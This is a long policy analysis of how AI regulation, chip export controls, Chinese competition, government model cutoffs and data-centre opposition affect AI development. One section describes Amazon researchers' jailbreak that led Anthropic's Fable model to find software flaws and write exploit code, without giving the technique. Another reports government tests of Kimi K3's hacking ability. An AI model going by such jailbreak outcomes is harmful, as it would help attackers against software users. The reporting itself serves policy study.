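He then compared this with the effect of chip exports, using the Institute for Progress think tank's projections of how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Washington also allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, about 1.7 times as much.

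Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each further tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, his ratios convert to leads as follows.

| Change | American compute as a multiple of China's | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laws add 2% to training costs | 10 falls to 9.8 | 3–6 days |
| Safety laws add 10% | 10 falls to 9.1 | 2–4 weeks |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 31 falls to 10 | 6–12 months |
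| Large legal chip sales | 31 falls to 1.7 | 15–30 months |

The last two rows cover compute added in a single year, so losses of that size would build up only if the ratios persisted. Even so, by these figures, chips matter far more than safety laws. Alexander notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including the White House adviser David Sacks, also wanted to sell China more chips. Some people defend such sales by arguing that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. When Alexander asked them whether much stricter safety laws would strengthen American companies in the same way, they returned to the view that obstacles are harmful.

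His estimate covers only mild laws like these. A licence to train, or a ban on releasing certain models, could cost much more. He also thinks that rules on the *use* of AI, such as Colorado's, are a bigger threat to America's position. He believes China expects to stay somewhat behind on models and to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. He accepts that regulation could easily harm small businesses that use AI, but rejects the same claim about the companies that train frontier models.

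### Does safety work slow everyone down?

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the writer Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's steps but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a company can't keep safety work separate from everything else it does. Facebook's legal department has around 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than that because other employees have to wait for the lawyers and work around them. He also worries that compliance work would put off the young researchers AI companies want to hire, and that rules accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008.

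Alexander replied that his figure already included friction. He said he had multiplied his direct estimate of 0.1 per cent by ten to cover complexity, staff and delay, so adding more would count friction twice. Krishnan answered that friction limits how fast an organisation can move, and that Alexander was wrong to treat it as a tax.

Neither Alexander nor Krishnan had measurements. Alexander's factor of ten came from a few conversations, and the Facebook example shows that an indirect cost exists but not how large it is. Krishnan concedes that Facebook presumably finds its lawyers worth the delay. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI complained that its new safeguards had delayed research. This supports Krishnan's account of how such costs arise, although no safety law required those safeguards.

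They also disagreed about whether safety laws might help the United States in the race. Alexander argued that security rules would make models harder for Chinese spies to steal, and that chips would be harder to smuggle if they reported their location. Krishnan replied that companies already protect models worth billions of dollars, and that theft didn't seem to be driving Chinese progress. He nevertheless thought most of the rules then under discussion would not yet turn the United States into "the Brussels of AI", so the two disagreed mainly about later, stricter rules.

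### Chip controls as a test of slowing AI abroad

American export controls on chips are the best available test of whether one government can slow AI in another country. They are also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is unstoppable, because officials who restrict chips to slow Chinese AI must believe that it can be slowed.

The controls began in October 2022 and became stricter in 2023, but some chips have always got past them. Alexander writes that Chinese developers mostly trained on chips they had stockpiled earlier or smuggled through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. They could also use chips outside China. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a broad export rule it had inherited, which left the status of Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries unclear. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source's estimate that hundreds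 of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked firms abroad in this way. A year later the Commerce Department stated in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that any company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates. It tightened the rules on overseas data centres again in November 2026, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

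Meanwhile, Washington began to allow the direct sales that Alexander had feared. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, and in January officials began considering licences case by case. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported no sales by late February. The first shipments came to less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue of $89 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). In the following quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same family and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2 per cent of the $108 billion in revenue Nvidia had forecast for the quarter, so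 these sales do not explain the fall to a ratio of 1.7.

Beijing was part of the reason, because China's government also approved H200 imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had American licences for up to 100,000 chips each, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China. A government that mainly wanted the best models as soon as possible would presumably have let the chips in. This supports Alexander's argument that China would work towards independence in chips whether or not Americans sold it theirs.

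Chinese chipmakers have taken much of China's AI chip market from Nvidia. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, puts their share of China's AI servers at 41 per cent in 2025 and Nvidia's at 55 per cent, down from about 95 per cent in 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company had ceded the Chinese market to Huawei and others (Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026)). William Dally told the Senate in 2023 that customers would switch and that leadership of the field would move with them. Customers have switched, but leadership has not yet moved.

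The effect of the export controls on Chinese models is harder to determine. Abiri thinks the controls achieved little. He points to DeepSeek, which matched one of OpenAI's best models in January 2025 using chips that Nvidia had weakened for export. DeepSeek put the training cost at $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, though Abiri admits that the full development cost was probably much higher. In response to such claims, Alexander says Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones once all the chips are counted. Krishnan says DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named access to chips as his biggest obstacle.

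That last piece of evidence seems the most persuasive, since the head of a company celebrated for doing without the best chips has little reason to invent a shortage. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers but certainly did not stop them. The size of the delay is unknown, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls, and because American companies also had far more money.

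### How close Chinese models came in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model yet. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China's lag had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

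Kimi K3 did much worse in government tests of its hacking ability. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American evaluators gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most capable American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

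Some estimates of the overall gap compare models' scores. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in spring 2026 (Caixin Global (2026)), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)), and a Chinese state newspaper put it at about 3 per cent in October (China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)). These percentages are hard to interpret because two models that answer nearly every question correctly will have close scores even if one is much better at the hardest tasks, as the hacking tests showed.

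Other estimates measure the gap by how many months earlier an American model reached the same level. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The American government's testing centre found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in April 2026 (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

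A lead of four to eight months is much shorter than the one to two years that Alexander inferred from compute, which makes Krishnan's objection more important. A law that raises costs by 2 per cent uses up just under 1 per cent of the lead, whatever the lead's length, but a fixed delay uses up a larger share of a shorter lead. If every new model had to wait a month for a review, that month would be 4–8 per cent of Alexander's lead and 14 per cent of a seven-month lead. The delay would matter less if the company could train its next model during the review.

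The same figures cast doubt on the assumption that China would make the same advances even if the United States didn't. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese developers have followed closely, but their ability to lead is untested. Following is easier because followers can see what worked for the leader. They can also use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results, and Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) notes that critics accuse Chinese companies of copying the top American systems.

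If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, an American slowdown would slow China too. The fraction of lost work that rivals make up, *m*, would then be well below 1, at least at first. But after a year or so of American restraint, Chinese companies might catch up and take the lead. An American slowdown would therefore give the whole world some extra time, though perhaps not much more than the length of the current American lead.

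### The open-weights letter

Eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter defending open-weight models. Reports of a revived White House push to ban Chinese models had appeared four days earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The government had also issued an export order on Anthropic's models in June. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 235 by 2 August. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not.

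Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) presents American AI as fragile. The signatories write that a strong American AI ecosystem "is not a foregone conclusion" and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would "drive innovation overseas". Huang shared the letter in his first post on X and wrote that AI would "be built by every country" (The State of AI). His prediction is consistent with the letter's warning in the same way that Dally's two claims are consistent with each other.

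The warning about relocation is more plausible for open-weight models than for AI in general. If American companies stopped publishing weights, their users could download Chinese ones the same day. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones for routine tasks. But a ban on Chinese models would remove competitors from the American market and might help American developers of open models. The letter never mentions China, so the signatories don't explain how such a ban would drive innovation overseas.

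They concede that nobody can take weights back after release, but they still want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". For a dangerous model, this would mean waiting until it had hurt somebody, when it could no longer be recalled. Their better argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Its strength depends on whether a given model helps defenders more than attackers, which somebody would have to test before release.

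The signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run downloaded models, and many smaller signatories build products on those models. The letter defends distillation as a legitimate technique but accepts that companies may act against unlawful copying of closed models. A government that wanted to keep China from following closely would probably start by restricting distillation.

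### China's own rules

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, but people who make the race argument often assume that it has no rules to slow it down. In January 2025 Sacks wrote that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not."

Those rules took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must file details of their algorithms, pass a security assessment and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". Regulators had dropped two stricter provisions from the draft, a general licensing requirement and a demand that output be accurate. Even so, Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, waited about six months for its assessment, according to research cited by Abiri.

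After that, approvals came faster. Eleven companies had cleared the process by early September 2023, and regulators approved more than 40 models in about six months to January 2024. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Over roughly the same period, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers, fell from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent.

This is good evidence against the claim that mandatory review before launch must kill an AI industry, but weaker evidence about laws on frontier development. The Chinese rules cover products for the public, so a laboratory can train and experiment with a model without approval. For frontier research, *c*, the fraction of work that the rule removes, may have been close to zero, as it probably was under SB 53. Chinese developers also had government backing and little American competition at home. A count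 of registered services also leaves out those that companies abandoned because of the rules.

The reviews also concentrate on political content, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the British and American tests. China's experience is therefore weak evidence of how much a strict rule on dangerous capabilities would burden the industry. It does show that a government can delay a leading company's main product for months without losing the industry.

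### Mutually assured deregulation

In "Mutually Assured Deregulation", Abiri calls the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Politicians who accept it plan to win first and regulate afterwards. Abiri argues that each government drops rules because it fears the other will, so neither gains much ground and both end up with more dangerous technology. The title adapts "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War doctrine under which neither side could attack without being destroyed.

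He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules cause serious delay, and if being first adds more to a country's security than careless development takes away. He denies all three. He writes that leads vanish within months, citing Chatbot Arena scores, and that good rules can speed companies up by giving them certainty. He also argues that fast, unregulated development helps hostile states spread disinformation, puts biological weapons within more people's reach, and makes it more likely that somebody will build a system nobody can control.

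Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is the weakest part of his argument. He reports that firms in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision raised more money than others, but firms that get into such schemes may be better to begin with. He cites a survey in which investors wanted clear regulation, but it concerned digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He also notes that American drug reviews fell from a median of 26.6 months to 9.9. This shows that good funding can make a regulator faster, but the relevant comparison for the race is with no review at all. The studies of the GDPR provide better evidence on digital businesses, and they found real damage. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do harm, and gives the example of American banking rules that raised costs by more than $50 billion a year.

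A more serious objection is that Abiri's argument about short leads also weakens the case for national rules. If dangerous capabilities spread to other countries within months, an American safety law can't keep them away from terrorists for long. A Chinese company could publish an open-weight model with the same abilities, and no American regulator could recall it. Abiri's opponents can accept his account of diffusion and conclude that rules at home are futile.

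There are two answers to this. First, a law can still prevent accidents inside American companies, which currently build the most capable systems. Second, a delay of some months is useful if people use it to improve defences, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers have tools to find them. Both are good reasons for rules at home, but neither solves the problem of what happens after the delay.

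A short lead could also matter more than Abiri allows. If AI systems speed up AI research, a country that is six months ahead may pull further ahead. Even someone who cares only about safety might want a cautious country to have a lead, because it could then slow down at the critical moment without falling behind. Dario Amodei argued along these lines in his Senate testimony about securing the chip supply chain, for protecting the lead and then using part of it to slow down. This argument does not support protecting the lead by having no rules.

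Abiri wants countries to coordinate, and Alexander notes that even the campaign group Pause AI asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. If both countries kept such a treaty, neither could pull ahead while the other paused, which would remove the race argument's main objection. So far the two countries have agreed to very little. Abiri reads the declaration that governments signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit as binding them only to meet again.

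## Two cases of governments cutting off a model: Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026

Most of the rules discussed so far made AI companies publish documents, pay for compliance or delay a launch. In two well-known cases, a democratic government got a leading company to switch off a model people were already using. Italy's data protection authority did this to ChatGPT in spring 2023, and the US Commerce Department did it to Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026.

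### Italy and ChatGPT

The Italian authority, the Garante, announced its order on 31 March 2023. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the Garante's main objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting and storing masses of personal data to train its models. The Garante also complained that OpenAI hadn't told people it was using their data, that ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and that nothing stopped young children from signing up. Eleven days before the order, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations.

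According to *Beyond Code* (2025), the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data rather than blocking a website, and OpenAI complied by disabling access for users in Italy.

In April the Garante published a list of conditions, and OpenAI met enough of them to resume service on 28 April. OpenAI published a fuller explanation of how it trains models on personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It also claimed a "legitimate interest" in using the data, one of the legal grounds the GDPR allows.

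The Garante accepted changes that took OpenAI four weeks and did not require it to retrain the model. If the Garante had fully enforced its main objection, it could have made every large language model unlawful in the EU, since they all learn from text about real people. Anyone forecasting a law's effects therefore also has to predict how a regulator will enforce it, because someone reading only the order of 31 March could reasonably have predicted the end of chatbots in Europe.

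The block probably cost OpenAI little money. The Garante kept investigating and fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI contested the fine, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which would put that revenue below €1 million.

### What happened to Italian programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky used the sudden block to study how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. They collected public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared changes in Italy with changes in nearby countries. Jia and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to study venture deals after the GDPR. Kreitmeir and Raschky published two versions of their study, with different results.

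| | April 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 8,200 | More than 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Working days compared | 2 before, 2 after | 4 before, 4 after |
| Main measure | Software releases | Several broad measures of coding activity |
| Main result | Releases fell by about half among users who listed an organisation | No significant change in overall output |

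The first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), concluded that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50 per cent for two business days and then recovered. That figure refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program, by users who listed an organisation. The chance that one of these users published a release on a given day fell from about 2.4 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

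The second version supersedes the first and does not include the finding of a 50 per cent fall. Less experienced programmers (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) did more without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but resolved fewer reported bugs and requests.

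Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code that they couldn't easily correct, though they acknowledge that it may instead have distracted them. They conclude that such bans can harm society, but their revised results support this only weakly. They have also replaced their earlier finding of a 50 per cent fall, so that figure is not good evidence that AI rules badly damage productivity. A block today would probably hurt programmers more, because coding models are much better than they were in 2023.

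Italians could also get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location by routing the connection through another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale, and over the week they averaged 21 points above the expected level. Use of the harder-to-detect entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. The study therefore measures a partial block, and covers only the first of its four weeks.

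### An order against licensing

Ten days before the American cutoff, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a move. He had planned to sign a broader version in May but cancelled after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He said he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of" America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

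Trump signed the final version, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June. It opens by presenting regulation as a threat to AI, attributing the American lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order then tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, where the draft had reportedly allowed 90. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A final clause says that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

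The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme doesn't cover developers who decline to take part. The agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it didn't exist when Anthropic released its next models a week later.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer restrictions and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing flaws in their own software. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release (Freifeld (2026)).

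Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. Violations carried criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

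Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something and takes effect immediately. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

It isn't clear that the law allowed this. A person in Paris who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export, since the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But it also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in listed countries, such as China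 and Russia, and applied it to foreigners from every country.

Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible on its face. He notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order.

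### How dangerous was the flaw?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. The researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He called the result close to a working cyberweapon and said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, the company refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the flaws as minor and already known. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same flaws,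 and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic's account of the danger is better supported, although it was testing its own product. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but said that another part of the department did such evaluations (S&P Global (2026)). According to Anthropic, researchers from that part had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Whether Anthropic ignored a reasonable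 request is harder to judge, because the only accounts come from the two sides.

Anthropic also made a fragility claim. If the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, the company wrote, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". This follows if no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, which Anthropic believes. But the government didn't apply that standard, even to Anthropic. It let Fable return once the company had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. (The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.)

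On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved American organisations to use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

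### Customers, rivals and revenue

Fable had been available for only three days when it disappeared (Gartner, 2026), so few customers can have depended on it. Anthropic's other models kept working. Losing Mythos may have mattered more to the organisations that used it to defend their networks. The European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

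Anthropic's sales growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. The company's annualised revenue, which is a month's sales multiplied by 12, rose 38 per cent, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July (Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). The most optimistic investors had expected more than $80 billion. Fable's weak sales probably contributed to the shortfall too. By late August it made up only about 11 per cent of business spending on Anthropic's tools, in data from 70,000 companies, and analysts mostly blamed its price. In July these companies spent three and a half times as much on the older Opus 4.8 as on Fable, according to figures in Willison's post on the same story (2026).

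Hammond also quotes an economist who thinks the administration's data retention rules deterred customers. But Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that it had itself required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to catch jailbreaks. Some of the customers' reluctance may therefore be due to the company's own safety policy.

In late June, OpenAI, the obvious company to benefit from Anthropic's suspension, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. It complained that such reviews were not sustainable. After the full launch in July, OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 35 per cent in less than two months, but GPT-5.6 was good and much cheaper than Fable, so there is little reason to credit this growth to the suspension.

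Relations between Anthropic and the government improved too. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick said in September. "They've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). Even so, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue and customers (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). Prospectuses list many hypothetical risks, but this one had already happened. Growth slowed in the third quarter, after the models had returned (Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026)). The company had $131 billion on hand, so it could have survived a much longer suspension of one model.

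### Mueller's two stories

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues in an analysis for the Internet Governance Project (2026) that the June events exposed a contradiction that had been building for years. He writes that two stories have driven AI policy. In one, AI may escape human control and cause a catastrophe, so governments should slow it down together. In the other, AI is a race between nations, so each government should speed up its own companies and hold back its rival's. Mueller writes that many powerful people want to believe both at once, and that the Trump administration "wobbles between the two, unpredictably and incoherently".

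Mueller calls the executive order schizophrenic because Trump praises light regulation in its first section and gives security agencies a role in reviewing models in its third. Ten days later, in his view, the Commerce Department did exactly what Trump had promised in the order not to do.

Mueller's claim goes slightly too far legally. The order's clause on licensing limits only what that section authorises, and Lutnick relied on export law instead. In practice Mueller is right, because a company that needs a licence before foreigners can use its model needs a licence to sell it worldwide. Kessler himself linked export controls to the order when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary route. That route is not very voluntary if the government can switch off the models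 of companies that don't follow it.

The two stories are more compatible than Mueller allows. Lutnick's stated reason was that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might get hold of the models. A government can worry about that without fearing runaway AI, and one that believes it is in a race has an obvious motive to keep its best models from its rivals. Mueller notes that the race story encourages governments to shut foreigners out and even to license American AI. The June order therefore looks more like a conflict within the race story, between protecting an advantage and letting the company that holds it sell its product.

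He makes a similar charge against Anthropic. Some of its employees signed the July letter asking for an international effort to pace AI, while the company wants to deny chips to China. These positions can also be consistent, because a secure lead would give the United States room to set strict safety standards, as Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023.

The administration's conduct is much harder to reconcile with its claim that AI is fragile. In December 2025 Trump warned that state rules would destroy AI in its infancy. Six months later his Commerce Secretary withdrew a leading model worldwide in one evening by private letter, a power that none of those state laws gave an official. The AI industry nonetheless grew by 38 per cent.

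After the episode, Anthropic still wanted the government to have the power to block models, but under a statute with clear standards and a fair process. The events of June help explain the bill it circulated in the autumn, which would require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a model. Mueller prefers a third account, in which AI is one part of a global digital economy and markets mostly set its pace. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. Mueller's account gives a government little guidance about a model that can break into computers, unless it is willing to leave the matter to the market.

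### Why the blocks worked, and what they left alone

Both governments succeeded quickly because a single company ran each model on computers it controlled and chose to obey. A letter could not have had the same effect on a model that people had already downloaded. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable on the flaws in Amazon's report, comes from China's Moonshot AI, whose models are mostly open-weight.

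Neither government told anyone to stop training. Anthropic released another model, Opus 5, on 24 July, so it must have been working on that model during the suspension or very soon after. In the first section's model, *c*, the share of development work that the rule removed, was close to zero in both countries. Chatham House likewise argues, about the American order, that restrictions on release don't slow development at the frontier.

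The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees was an exception. For two weeks, some of the people who build the company's models couldn't use the newest ones, and Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude researchers needed to fix the safeguards. If the ban had lasted, some of them would presumably have looked for work in countries where they could use the best models. Neither the Italian nor the American block lasted long enough to make development relocate in this way.

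The quick recoveries are also limited evidence that AI companies can withstand a ban, because both blocks ended before they could do much harm. They ended early because OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to settle, as did the US government. Rozenshtein observed that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Officials who share that worry will tend to lift a ban early, so the bans available for study will mostly be ones that a company could survive.

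## Data centres, investors and the fear of a construction slowdown

The models that Italy and the United States cut off ran in data centres, which need land, electricity, specialised chips and a lot of borrowed money. A town can refuse a building permit far more easily than a country can suppress an algorithm, so blocking construction is a likely way for regulation to slow AI. Many American towns tried to block data centres in 2026, and in November investors began to fear that they would succeed.

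### The size of the build-out and who owns it

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so it doubles roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

The largest sites now use as much electricity as cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee came second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, came third with 824. These are estimates from satellite images, permits and similar evidence, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order could easily be wrong. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would be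 more than twice as large as any of these by 2028.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, 84 per cent more than in 2024. Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600–700 billion for 2026. These four companies and Oracle are the five largest *hyperscalers*, firms that run enormous data centres and rent out much of the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the five owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from hyperscalers.

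This concentration makes a halt easier to enforce. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. A team of inspectors could visit all of them in a year, without having to find every programmer who knows how to train a model. Most of the owners are large American companies, which are subject to American courts. Borretti's argument that something so centralised can't be inevitable is most convincing when applied to data centres.

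Even if all data-centre construction stopped tomorrow, a rich AI developer could keep adding compute for some time by outbidding other customers for existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers combined probably used less than half. A construction ban would therefore affect recommendation systems and small cloud customers before frontier models. It would constrain frontier developers more in a few years, if they have taken over most of the supply by then.

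Efficiency gains also make limits on data centre construction less effective. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did nearly 1.8 times as much of this work. Owners can also install newer chips in existing data centres. A cap on a site's megawatts would restrain AI less each year unless regulators kept lowering it.

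Concentration also doesn't help much with models that people have already downloaded, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one, and sites below 100 megawatts are hard for Epoch AI to find. Sites abroad are a smaller problem for now. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and American chip export controls make it harder for China to build a bigger one. But friendly countries can buy the same chips as American firms, and they could host sites that American towns reject.

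### Towns that refused

The research firm Data Center Watch has tried to add up the projects that ran into local opposition. Its first summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found 142 activist groups in 24 states. Fortune (2026) reported that there were 396 groups by the end of 2025 and 833 three months later.

| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed |
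|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | $64 billion ($18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed) |
| April–June 2025 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | about $130 billion (at least 75 projects) |

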